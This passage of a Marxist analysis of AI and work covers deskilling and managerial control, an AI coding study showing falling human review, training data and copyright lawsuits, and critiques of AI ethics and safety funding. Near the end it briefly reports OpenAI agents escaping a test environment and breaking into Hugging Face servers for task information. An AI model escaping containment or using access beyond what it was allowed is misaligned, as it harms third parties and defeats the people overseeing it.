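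Andrew Friedman observed that close supervision provokes resistance, so managers often give workers some freedom instead, hoping they will use it for the firm. He called this responsible autonomy. Richard Edwards described how control changed as firms grew, from a boss's direct orders, to machinery that sets the pace (as Alquati's conveyor did), to written rules and career ladders. Michael Burawoy studied a machine shop where workers treated their output quotas as a game called "making out". They enjoyed beating the quota and competing with each other, and Burawoy argued that this led them to work hard for the owner by consent, rather than through the coercion Braverman had expected.

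These are improvements, but if managers can gain control both by taking away workers' freedom and by granting it, a theory of control no longer predicts what will happen to anyone's job.

Deskilling is easier to test, at least in principle, but the evidence is mixed. New technology often creates a need for new skills while it breaks up old ones. Skill is also hard to measure, and Deranty and Corbin (2022) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and work* that a job can look skilled or unskilled depending on who is judging. Qin and Cheon report that AI that gives workers orders reduces their autonomy at every skill level. This supports Braverman's argument about control, but it does not rule out different effects when people use AI in other ways.

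### Two ways to automate a machine tool

The American historian David Noble asked whether the wish for control affects which machines get built, as well as how owners use them. Panzieri had asserted that it does but offered no case to prove it. Noble studied the case of the automatic machine tool, first in *Social Choice in Machine Design* and then in a book, *Forces of Production* (1984).

By the 1940s, machines could already make large numbers of identical metal parts, but a skilled machinist still had to cut small batches on a machine tool. In 1946 and 1947, just after a large strike at the company, General Electric engineers in Schenectady, New York, built a system called record-playback. A machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them to make the rest.

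The rival system was numerical control. From 1949, the US Air Force paid for its development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A programmer described the part mathematically and converted the description into commands for the cutting tool, so no machinist had to make a first copy.

| | Record-playback | Numerical control |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the program | a machinist's recorded movements | a mathematical description of the part |
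| Who makes the program | the machinist, on the shop floor | a programmer, usually in an office |
| What happens to the machinist's skill | the machine stores it | the programmer tries to do without it |
| Main early backer | General Electric | US Air Force |

Doing without the machinist's skill was harder than the engineers had assumed. They treated the programming as a minor matter because they did not know how much unwritten knowledge machinists used, such as how a cut sounds when it is about to go wrong. The military spent $62 million on development alone. The machines performed poorly at first and were too expensive for small firms.

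Noble gave two kinds of reason for the choice of numerical control over record-playback. Some concerned relations between firms. Aircraft manufacturers needed parts with complicated curves, the Air Force covered their costs, and neither had much reason to prefer something a small workshop could afford. The others concerned relations between managers and workers. An engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds and output, whereas numerical control gave that control to management. Noble thought this mattered a great deal to the managers. But numerical control did not have to take planning away from the shop floor. Noble described a Norwegian arms factory at Kongsberg where, with a strong union, the operators edited the programs.

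The Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble* describes the book's "distinctly polarized reception". Kuttner and Fallows argued over it in *The New York Review of Books*. Kuttner, president of a tool and die company, wrote that the big aerospace plants made up fewer than 10% of numerical control installations. In a typical small job shop, Kuttner wrote, the person who cut the metal also learned to program, which was the opposite of deskilling, "from bee to architect". The image comes from Marx, who wrote that even the worst architect, unlike the best bee, plans a structure before building it. Kuttner had a commercial interest in the technology, but was also in a position to know such shops. Fallows, a journalist who had reviewed the book, admired the history but thought its conclusions about deskilling were overstated.

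Their objection concerns the effects of numerical control after it spread, and leaves Noble's account of why it beat record-playback mostly intact. The difficulty with that account is that control was only one of several motives. Noble himself granted that record-playback had technical shortcomings. It could not record a shape that no machinist could cut, and some aircraft parts had such shapes. Nobody spent $62 million on fixing it, so no one knows how good it could have become.

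Britain offers a rough comparison. According to Hamilton (1997), British firms started four numerical control projects in the mid-1950s but abandoned them all when the expected market failed to appear. British managers presumably wanted control over their machinists as much as American managers did. If so, that desire was not enough to sell the machines, and Air Force money probably explains more of the American outcome than managers' desire for control does.

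It is also doubtful that record-playback favored workers. When a machinist records the movements that make a perfect part, the owner gets a copy of the skill and can play it back after dismissing the machinist. Machine learning resembles record-playback more than numerical control in this respect, because models are trained on recordings of what people did.

### Knowledge that stays with the workers

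Braverman and Noble held that managers can take knowledge from workers and keep it in an office or on a tape. From the late 1980s, several Italian writers with roots in Tronti's movement argued that this was becoming impossible. Their school is called post-operaismo, after *operaismo*, Italian for "workerism". They started from the "Fragment on Machines" but placed the general intellect in people. Paolo Virno wrote of "mass intellectuality", the ability to speak, learn and cooperate that nearly everyone has. Maurizio Lazzarato called work that produces information, culture or relationships "immaterial labour". Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri built a political theory on both ideas in *Empire* (2000).

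Post-operaists argue that workers who organise their own cooperation need the employer less and less. For example, much of what the programmers who keep a large website running know is in their conversations, in who asks whom and how they settle disagreements. The employer can own the computers but not this ability, and cannot plan the cooperation in advance because the programmers invent it as they go. On this view, the employer's profit starts to look like rent, which is income from controlling access to something scarce rather than from producing it. Karakilic (2016), who interviewed wage workers and studied a case in the digital economy, describes capital as changing from a vampire, which has to organise its victims' work, into a parasite, which just takes a share.

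Tronti did not accept this. According to Mandarini, he agreed that new kinds of worker had appeared, but objected to putting them at the centre of politics and cutting the link to industrial workers and their organisations. Pasquinelli (2014), in *Italian Operaismo and the Information Machine*, uses Alquati's work to argue that industrial workers were already information workers. If so, this kind of knowledge is not new, and employers have long dealt with it without becoming parasites as a result.

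Interviews are also weak evidence of autonomy. Burawoy's machinists felt that they were playing their own game, and he thought this was why they worked so hard for someone else. A better test would be whether workers could leave and carry on without the firm. Programmers sometimes can, but only if they can pay for computers and reach customers. Language models raise a further problem because developers train them on what people write to each other, including programmers' discussions. James Steinhoff has therefore argued, against the post-operaists, that capital can absorb this knowledge into machines.

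### A company that ordered twice the output

Programmers are a good test of these predictions because they are highly skilled and work with a lot of freedom, and AI now writes much of their code. Qin and Cheon expect little relief for such workers. They argue that "labour-saving" machines reduce the labour needed for each product but not the labour done each day, because competition makes owners sell more products.

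*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. The researchers had records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and logs of each developer's use of the AI tools. The company did not limit how much AI the developers could use.

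| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Days active per month | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Pull requests per active day | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Activity outside usual hours | 7% | 11% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

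Output doubled, but AI's share of the increase is less certain. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output by 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. The size of the effect is less certain than the fact that output rose because of AI, since developers chose when to start using it and other methods give smaller effects.

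Developers in the study worked slightly longer, but extra days explain at most a fifth of the increase. The study cannot separate more intense work from higher productivity because its records contain no measure of effort. A developer who finishes 2.5 pull requests a day instead of 1.4 may be working harder or may have a better tool. The records also contain no wages, so nobody can calculate from them whether the owners' share grew.

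Spending on one of the tools rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. In Marx's terms, this spending is constant capital. It is growing fast in a trade that had used little of it, although $856 a month is still small compared with a programmer's salary.

Junior developers did not catch up with their seniors, contrary to a simple deskilling story in which AI makes experience worthless. Output rose by 27% for ordinary developers and by about 40% for more senior ones, a difference too small to be statistically reliable. It rose by 44% in newer code but only 12% in repositories from before 2022, and the second figure is not reliably different from zero. Perhaps old code depends on knowledge that only people who have worked on it have, but the newer repositories also use more modern technology. The gain also grew as developers used the tools more, which would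 fit the post-operaist view if the developers were learning something that the company could not simply order. But more productive developers also use the tools more, and none of these figures measures what a developer can still do without AI.

The largest increase, 86%, was among managers, many of whom had written little code before. Braverman described managers taking over the planning and leaving the execution to others, but these managers were doing some of the execution themselves. This could mean that AI reunites planning and execution, or that managers now depend less on the people they manage.

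The evidence on control fits Friedman and Burawoy better than Braverman. The company's order had very little immediate effect. Output rose when each developer started using AI, and kept rising with use. This resembles responsible autonomy, in which the company sets the target and lets workers choose the method. The company could also see each developer's monthly AI use, but the study does not cover what managers did with that information.

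Each reviewer also had to deal with twice as many pull requests. Reviewers coped by approving more of them without comment, and the company handed more of the reviewing to AI, which neither Taylor nor Braverman would have predicted. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, though these figures would not show slower damage. In Braverman's account, knowledge that workers lose goes to the managers. At this company, some of it may not have reached them, because the managers were not reading the code either and other firms owned the commercial models that wrote most of it.

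This was one company, and an unusually favourable one for AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those that did. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few heavy users probably account for it. Among contributors who run fleets of AI agents, people reviewed about half of pull requests in early 2024 and later less than 30%.

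## Training data as extraction, 2000–2026

General Electric paid the machinist whose movements it recorded, but most of the people whose writing, pictures and code went into language models never worked for the firms that trained them. Many had posted the material years earlier for friends or fellow hobbyists. Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI*, a Marxist essay of 2026, calls this the "theft" of all past intellectual labour. Marx himself objected to the word in 1865, when he criticised Proudhon's slogan that property is theft, because theft presupposes property and so cannot explain it. Marxists have offered several other accounts of what a firm gains from material that people made without pay. Most are older than language models, and they disagree mainly about whether the unpaid people produce value.

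### Users as unpaid workers

The oldest account concerns television. The Canadian economist Smythe (1977), in *Communications*, complained that Marxists treated the mass media as a source of ideology and neglected their economics. He argued that commercial broadcasters sell audiences to advertisers, and he compared programmes to the free lunch that bars once offered to attract drinkers. In his view, viewers work for the advertisers when they learn which brands to buy. Jhally (1982), in *Probing the Blindspot*, thought the idea of the audience as a commodity needed much more theory to be defensible.

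The internet made the idea more plausible because users visibly produce things. America Online had about 15,000 volunteers, many of whom hosted its chat rooms, and in early 1999 seven of them asked the US Department of Labor whether the company owed them back wages. In *Free Labor*, first published in 2000, Terranova (2003) used their case to argue that the internet economy depends on work that is unpaid and freely given. Terranova called this labour only "sometimes exploited", since many people enjoyed it.

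Christian Fuchs argues that platforms always exploit their users' labour. In *Critical Perspectives on Digital Capitalism*, Allmer, Arslan and Fuchs (2024) begin with the claim that Facebook and Google "exploit our digital labour". In Fuchs's theory, users produce the data that a platform sells to advertisers, and because they get no wage, all their time online is surplus labour. The rate of surplus value, which was 100% for Marx's spinner, is therefore infinite for a user.

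Taken literally, this implies an implausibly large amount of value. Suppose three billion people spend half an hour a day on a platform, or about 550 billion hours a year. If each hour added even $10 of value, they would produce $5.5 trillion a year, far more than any company takes in. Fuchs could reply that an hour of scrolling counts for much less than an hour of skilled work, or that other firms end up with most of the value. But then one could no longer tell from the platform's accounts whether its users produce value at all.

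Another objection is that scrolling and posting are not wage labour. Unlike a spinner in a mill, a user does not need the platform to earn a living, and nobody sets her hours. Competition forces a mill owner to cut the time each task takes, whereas a platform tries to keep its users online longer. It seems simpler to say that advertisers pay for access to users' attention out of profits they made elsewhere, so the platform's income is closer to rent.

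*From Terranova to Terra Firma* also criticizes Terranova for neglecting relations of power, and takes the lawsuits over unpaid online work as evidence that employment still matters. One of these suits concerned the Huffington Post, whose unpaid bloggers went on strike in 2011. Ross (2016), in *In Search of the Lost Paycheck*, recounts that Arianna Huffington told them to go ahead because nobody would notice, and that a class action then claimed $105 million on their behalf. A court dismissed it in 2012 because the writers had known they would not be paid. The ruling settled the legal question but not whether the site exploited them, because Marx's spinner also agrees to her terms of work and is still exploited.

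### Enclosure and data colonialism

Other writers start from Marx's account of land enclosure at the end of the first volume of *Capital*. English landowners turned common fields into private property, a process he called primitive accumulation. It made the land into capital and left the people who had lived from it with only their labour power to sell. The geographer David Harvey argued in 2003 that such seizures had never stopped, and renamed them accumulation by dispossession.

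Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias extended the argument to data in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that companies now treat everyday life as colonisers treated land and people, as a resource that is simply there for the taking. Companies do this by arranging everyday life so that it constantly leaves records. Couldry and Mejias call this data colonialism, and they compare terms of service to the proclamation that Spanish conquerors read out, in Spanish, to people who could not understand it. On their account, users need not be workers, because companies can appropriate life directly, without first turning it into labour. They base the comparison on what colonialism did for capitalism and grant that the violence differs, but conquest killed and enslaved people on a vast scale, and the name inevitably evokes that violence.

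In *The Assetization of Research*, Tvorun-Dunn applies Harvey's idea to language models and argues that training them on academic papers takes away the authors' ownership of their work. In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, written for scientists, Williams (2026) sees AI as the possible start of a new enclosure, this time of shared knowledge and culture.

Primitive accumulation, in Marx's sense, separated people from their means of production. A villager who lost the common, for example, had nowhere to graze a cow. A scraped text is a product, and a novelist whose book a company has copied still has both the book and the laptop used to write it. Williams accepts this difference, which is a serious one for anyone who wants to use Marx's term strictly.

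An author can still lose a livelihood if people flood the market with output from a model trained on many authors' work. Williams also fears for the commons itself, because volunteers and peer reviewers have to sort through masses of cheap machine-written text. Both losses come from what people do with the model after training. An illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator is in much the same position as a handloom weaver who lost work to the power loom in 1830, except that the generator was trained on illustrators' own work. Labour statistics, rather than the concept of "enclosure", are needed to establish how many illustrators are in this position.

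### Data as capital, as surveillance and as knowledge

Jathan Sadowski argued in *When Data Is Capital* (2019) that data is itself a form of capital, and that firms collect it as they accumulate money, without needing a use for each item. *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026), the law firm Sher Tremonte's summary of the Anthropic copyright case, reports that the company kept pirated copies for a central library of "all the books in the world" even after deciding not to train on them. Sadowski's theory explains this hoarding better than it explains profit, because books on a disk earn nothing until somebody pays for chips and engineers. In Marx's scheme, a dataset is at most constant capital and cannot add value.

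Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which reached many more readers, describes how Google found in the early 2000s that searches left behind more information about people than it needed to improve the search engine. Zuboff calls this excess "behavioural surplus". Companies use it to predict what people will do and sell the predictions to advertisers, and later they try to steer people so that the predictions come true. In Zuboff's account, users are the source of a raw material, rather than workers or the product.

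Shoshana Zuboff is not a Marxist. Evgeny Morozov, reviewing her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* in *The Baffler*, objected that ordinary competition for profit would explain what she attributes to a special logic of surveillance. A company that tracked nobody and lived on subscriptions could still have great power over its workers and customers, but a reader of the book might conclude that capitalism would be fine if companies stopped spying.

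Language models are evidence for Morozov's view here. Pretraining uses a recipe or a forum post as an example of how people write, regardless of who wrote it or what that person will buy next. Anthropic built its models without an advertising business. Zuboff's theory would fit a chatbot whose owner mined the conversations to sell advertisements.

In *The Nooscope Manifested* (2020), Matteo Pasquinelli and the artist Vladan Joler describe AI as an instrument of "knowledge extractivism". Training compresses patterns that run across millions of texts, such as turns of phrase and ways of solving a problem, into a statistical model. Pasquinelli had already argued in *Abnormal Encephalization in the Age of Machine Learning* (2016) that such machines imitate society rather than individual minds. This account is more accurate than Tvorun-Dunn's picture of a model that looks up and copies stored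 texts, although models do sometimes reproduce passages word for word. It also makes the question of debt harder, because it is unclear whom a firm should pay for extracting a pattern that no single author made.

### What a scraped text is worth

Suppose a retired engineer spent six hours in 2009 explaining bicycle gears on a forum, and a developer scraped the page in 2022 along with billions of others. She worked for her own reasons, under nobody's direction, years before the developer wanted the text. Her six hours do not count towards the model's value as Marx defines it, because value depends on the labour needed to produce a thing now, and another copy of her text takes a fraction of a second to make. The developer could scrape the page ten times without her doing any more work. The theory of unpaid labour therefore fits this case badly. It fits users' feedback to a chatbot somewhat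 better, because the developer asks for the feedback, gets new work each time and keeps the results to itself.

Marx's theory covers free inputs like the engineer's post. He wrote in *Capital* that science "costs the capitalist nothing", yet the capitalist still exploits it. Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel estimated in 2025 that paying people to write the training data of 64 language models from scratch would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models. Williams infers that the training material accounts for most of the models' value. This does not follow, because replacing something, such as the air in a factory, can cost far more than it adds to anyone's profit.

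In the third volume of *Capital*, Marx describes an industry in which most mills run on steam but one sits beside a waterfall. In simplified figures, each steam mill spends £100 and sells its output for £115. The waterfall mill spends only £90 and sells at the same price, so it makes £25 instead of £15. Marx argues that it earns the extra £10 because the other mills cannot get a waterfall. Whoever owns the land under the waterfall can therefore demand most of the £10 as rent. If every mill had a waterfall, competition would lower the price and the extra profit would disappear.

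Public text is available to every developer, like a waterfall beside every mill. Anyone can download Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, so free text makes all developers' models cheaper, and competition tends to pass the saving on to customers. Free text can explain why the industry exists, but not why one developer earns more than another, unless something keeps rivals out, such as the price of chips or data that nobody else has. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that part of developers' gain is rent because they do not bear the cost of producing the shared material and few of them can use it on this scale.

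Morozov has warned Marxists against seeing rent everywhere. He pointed out in 2022 that Google invests heavily and produces a service, as capitalist firms normally do. AI developers do the same, but a firm can both produce something and profit from excluding others. Developers who publish their models' weights provide a rough test of how much exclusion matters. They train on much the same public text as their competitors, but they cannot charge nearly as much for access because they have given up control of the model and anyone can download it.

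Rent therefore explains the private gain best, as long as the rent is taken to come from the model and the hardware rather than the text. Enclosure describes the change in property, as shared material is used to make a privately owned model. Neither account depends on the premise that only labour adds value.

### What the courts count as property

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for copyright infringement in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Sher Tremonte reports that he called the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to a person reading books and remembering them.

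Anthropic settled the piracy claims in 2025 for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval on July 20, 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) counts 482,460 eligible works and claims for 440,490 of them. Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per book, which authors and publishers often have to share. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, and authors give up only claims about copying before August 25, 2025. They can still sue over what the models produce. Anthropic told the court that it had not used either pirate collection to train any model it released commercially.

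The $1.5 billion is therefore a payment for how Anthropic got the books. Alsup had also found that the company could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. At $20 a copy, one copy of every work on the list would have cost less than $10 million, and the authors would have had no further claim under his ruling.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 American suits as of August 29, 2026. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) covers the main ones. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2025* reports the German case.

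| Case | Material | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic, California | books | training was fair use, the pirated library was not; settled |
| Kadrey v. Meta, California | books | fair use on the evidence presented, but the judge warned that floods of AI output could change this |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS, federal appeals court | summaries of legal rulings | not fair use; the product was a search tool that writes no new text |
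| News publishers and authors v. OpenAI and Microsoft, New York | news and books | pending |
| GEMA v. OpenAI, Munich | song lyrics | the court held OpenAI liable |

In the New York case, Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use* reports that Microsoft has asked the court to rule in its favor without a trial.

American judges disagree about whether the law should protect a market in training data. The appeals court in the ROSS case counted damage to such a market against the company that had copied. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), another law firm's commentary, contrasts this with the two California rulings. Alsup held that copyright does not entitle authors to that market. Judge Vince Chhabria, in the Meta case, thought the argument was circular, since an author loses a licence fee only if the law already requires a licence. Chhabria's reasoning is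 very close to what Marx said about capital. The text is the same either way, and a developer has to pay for it only if the courts establish that relation between owner and user.

The owner need not be the writer, either. Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026) explains that editors at Thomson Reuters wrote the summaries that ROSS used, but that the company holds the rights. The ruling protects one firm's property from another, and the editors get nothing from it beyond what their employer chooses to pay them.

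### Licensing deals, and whether payment is an answer

The same is true of many licensing deals. Tvorun-Dunn reports that the academic publisher Wiley earned $44 million from AI licences in 2024 and Taylor & Francis earned $75 million, and that neither let authors opt out. Publishers mostly do not pay researchers for journal articles.

News companies have more to bargain with. Digiday's *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* mentions a three-year agreement worth up to $50 million a year to News Corp. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*, reports that Anthropic, which had long relied on fair use, made a deal with the Associated Press in November. Some lawsuits have ended in business deals. Tobitt (2026), in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, records one such deal between the Brazilian newspaper Folha and OpenAI. The Copyright Alliance's *AI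 Copyright Lawsuit Developments in 2025* describes another, in which Universal Music settled with the music generator Udio and licensed its catalogue, reportedly letting each artist decide whether to take part.

Small publishers get much less. Google has more than 3,000 licensing partners, and in one pilot programme it pays publishers whose material improves its AI answers. Digiday's *A guide to Google’s AI licensing programs for publishers* reports payments ranging from under $1,000 over several months to more than $1 million a year. For several small and mid-sized publishers in the pilot, the payments were less than a thousandth of their advertising revenue.

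Developers are also changing what they pay for. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) logs deals in which training is becoming less important. Digiday explains that the value for news publishers now lies in live access, when a chatbot retrieves an article to answer a question. The rent account would predict this, because developers already have the old articles but a publisher can still withhold new ones. An article from 2015 may have taken as much work as one from 2026, but it earns less because its owner can no longer withhold it.

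It is unclear whether better payment would meet the Marxist objection. Collective licensing is the most ambitious attempt at it so far. Yahoo has become the first customer of the Internet Licensing Collective, which sells access to many publishers' material for a fee tied to the customer's revenue. Digiday's *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* cites an estimate by Mather Economics, a consultancy, that such schemes could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. Writers' share of that money would depend on their contracts.

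An essay on the website Bot Populi argues that the remedy depends on how one describes the problem. If the problem is a violation of intellectual property, the remedy is licences and stronger enforcement. If the problem is that firms are enclosing something that belongs to everyone, the remedies include publicly owned AI and collective bargaining by creative workers.

The history of English enclosure gives some reason to doubt that payment is enough. The commissioners who divided up a common usually gave a share to people who could prove a legal right to it. Cottagers who had used it only by custom often got little or nothing. Compensation helped make the new property secure. The Anthropic settlement covers only books with a registered copyright, so it would not cover the engineer who explained bicycle gears. Licence fees may also protect the largest developers, who can afford them more easily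 than a university or a cooperative, although the Internet Licensing Collective's co-founder says that fees tied to revenue leave room for newcomers.

But payment does not always turn shared knowledge into property. Publishers owned most of those 482,460 books, or shared the rights with the authors, long before anyone trained a model on them. Property rights can also protect a commons. Williams gives the example of the GNU General Public License, which uses copyright to require anyone who builds on a free program to keep the result free. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* proposes a public trust that would collect text from the internet and license it to developers for a share of their revenue. The engineer would then benefit as a member of the public without having to own her forum post, though the developers would still own the models.

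## Who steers research on AI ethics and safety, 2016–2026

AI developers pay many of the people who study whether their models do harm, and critics on the left argue that this funding determines which questions those researchers ask. The critics first made this argument about AI ethics, when it was still a larger field than AI safety, and later extended it to safety.

### Company principles and "ethics washing"

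In the second half of the 2010s, the large technology companies had a series of scandals. The consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used the data of millions of Facebook users for political campaigns, and Google was secretly working on vision systems for military drones. From 2016 on, companies began to publish principles for ethical AI. Steinhoff (2023) reports in *AI ethics as subordinated innovation network* that nearly all the big American companies had published principles by 2019, and that an inventory listed 167 sets of guidelines worldwide by early 2020. Most dealt with accountability, privacy and fairness, for which engineers can offer at least a partial technical fix, and hardly any mentioned welfare or ecology.

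Critics called this "ethics washing", after greenwashing by polluting firms, because they saw the principles as publicity that left the business unchanged. Rodrigo Ochigame argued in 2019 that companies promoted ethical AI to avoid legally enforceable restrictions. The principles seem to have had little effect. A survey of 211 software companies, which Steinhoff cites, found no notable influence on how the companies worked.

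### Steinhoff on the use of outside research

Steinhoff agrees that companies engage in ethics washing but thinks this explains too little. Many people who work on AI ethics are at universities, charities or small companies, and some are openly hostile to the big firms, so the field can't be just publicity. Studies of greenwashing also suggest that it rarely fools its audience, which makes it odd that companies would keep paying for ethics washing. Steinhoff therefore looks for a more direct economic benefit to companies.

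Steinhoff starts from Marx's definition of capital. If a firm spends on anything except making more money, its rivals overtake it, whatever its owner believes. Milton Friedman, an opponent of Marxism, also held that the only social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. On this view, ethics can guide a company only where it is profitable. Steinhoff calls the conflict between ethics and capital insoluble.

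He draws next on the economist Cecilia Rikap, who studies companies whose power rests on controlling knowledge. Such a company does much of its research with universities and smaller firms, but it sets the agenda and ends up owning most of what it can sell. Rikap calls these partners a "subordinated innovation network". She and Bengt-Åke Lundvall counted 6,447 publications by Google up to 2019, with 3,397 other organisations among the co-authors. Google shared ownership of only 65 of its 25,538 patents and patent applications.

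Steinhoff argues that AI ethics is a looser network of the same kind, in which nobody has to give orders. Suppose a philosopher has a company grant to study fairness in hiring software. If she concludes that fair software would cost more than any company will pay, her project ends and her funding probably does too. If she finds a way to measure bias that a company can add to its product, she can apply for another grant. She and her colleagues need to earn a living, so they have a reason to do the second kind of work. Steinhoff regards this as a form of planning, because the company's needs limit the research in advance. The company can then pick out the useful results. He thinks it mostly uses them to adjust a product after a scandal, so that people stop objecting while data collection continues.

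His test case is "operationalisation", the attempt to turn principles into working procedures. He discusses four examples:

- OpenAI released GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in stages because of worries about misuse. A 2020 report praised this as ethics in practice. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, developers rushed their own models out instead.
- Microsoft set up a committee, AETHER, through which employees could bring ethical concerns to management. The committee survived, but in early 2023 Microsoft laid off the separate team that was supposed to get such principles into its products.
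- The consultant Cansu Canca proposed ranking principles as core or instrumental, and calling in an ethics expert when core principles conflict. The method has no place for a conflict between a principle and profit.
- Jessica Morley and colleagues proposed "ethics as a service", with funding from a company that sold it. They admitted that the extra work might conflict with short-term commercial incentives.

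Steinhoff concludes that AI ethics as it stands is a "dead-end enterprise" and that worthwhile work would have to start by admitting the conflict with capital.

The examples support only part of the theory. They show companies dropping ethical procedures when in a hurry, as one would expect if ethics costs money. But the theory also requires companies to gain from the research, and it is hard to see what Microsoft gained from a team it laid off. The patent figures don't show such a gain either, because they cover everything Google does, and a paper on fairness seldom leads to a patent.

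Steinhoff calls the paper theoretical and says that it needs empirical work. A good start would be to use grant records to compare what researchers published before and after they took company money with the work of rejected applicants. If both groups ask the same questions, the money isn't steering them. One could also check whether companies use the results of particular ethics papers in their products.

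"Insoluble" seems too strong, because a rule that binds every competitor removes the disadvantage of obeying it. English mill owners could hardly afford to shorten the working day individually, but their industry survived the Factory Acts. Steinhoff could answer that those Acts resulted from a long political struggle, not from the work of ethics consultants, and Marx would have agreed.

### Longtermism and "TESCREAL"

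From 2023, warnings that AI might escape human control or kill everyone reached a much wider public. Work on these risks was partly funded by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar or hour. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary (2023) describes how the movement first focused on poverty and factory farming, and grew until its groups directed more than $400 million a year. Longtermism, which came out of effective altruism, gives great moral weight to effects on the far future.

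The philosopher Alice Crary had earlier accused effective altruists of "perpetuating the institutions that reliably produce the ills they address", a remark quoted in The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*. A donor who wants a measurable return will prefer mosquito nets to a campaign for land reform, because nobody can calculate what the campaign will yield. In April 2026 Crary gave a talk titled *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*.

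In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, an AI ethicist whom Google dismissed in 2020, and the philosopher Émile Torres group seven movements under one acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of these movements variously hope to enhance human beings, settle space, build superhuman machines or reason better. Gebru and Torres trace the movements' ideas to eugenics and argue that these ideas drive the race to build general AI. On this view, the people who build the systems and many of those who warn about them are part of the same project.

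In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp add the economic argument that longtermism focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models. They reason that companies make money if AI stays under control, and that profit no longer matters to anyone if it doesn't. They also point out that the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to AI safety research and, through a fellowship, placed an adviser with a US senator who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to letting them override everything else.

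Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, concedes that the label identifies some shared beliefs. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely decide the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections. But plenty of people who fear advanced AI have no interest in transhumanism, and Torres, like Yudkowsky, wants a moratorium on AI research.

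Brennan's main reply is that the disagreement is about facts. People who think AI might wipe out humanity within 30 years worry about AI, and people who don't think so worry more about climate change. This is right unless the risk is very small, in which case the philosophy matters too. A one-in-a-million risk to eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so someone who counts only the living may well put other problems first. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes Mikita Balesni, then at OpenAI, who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. That is at least 800 million expected deaths, which people can care about without accepting longtermism.

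The source of the money also doesn't show whether the risk is large or small. The Hartford Steam Boiler company has sold insurance against boiler explosions since 1866, so it has always profited from people's fear of them, but its inspectors were right that corroded boilers are dangerous. Funding can indirectly distort what people know, because evidence goes undiscovered when nobody pays to look for it. That is a good reason to fund independent research into the risk, but the critics still have to show that existing estimates are wrong.

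### The dismissals at OpenAI and the employees' letter

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its findings in late August. At the start of October OpenAI fired Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

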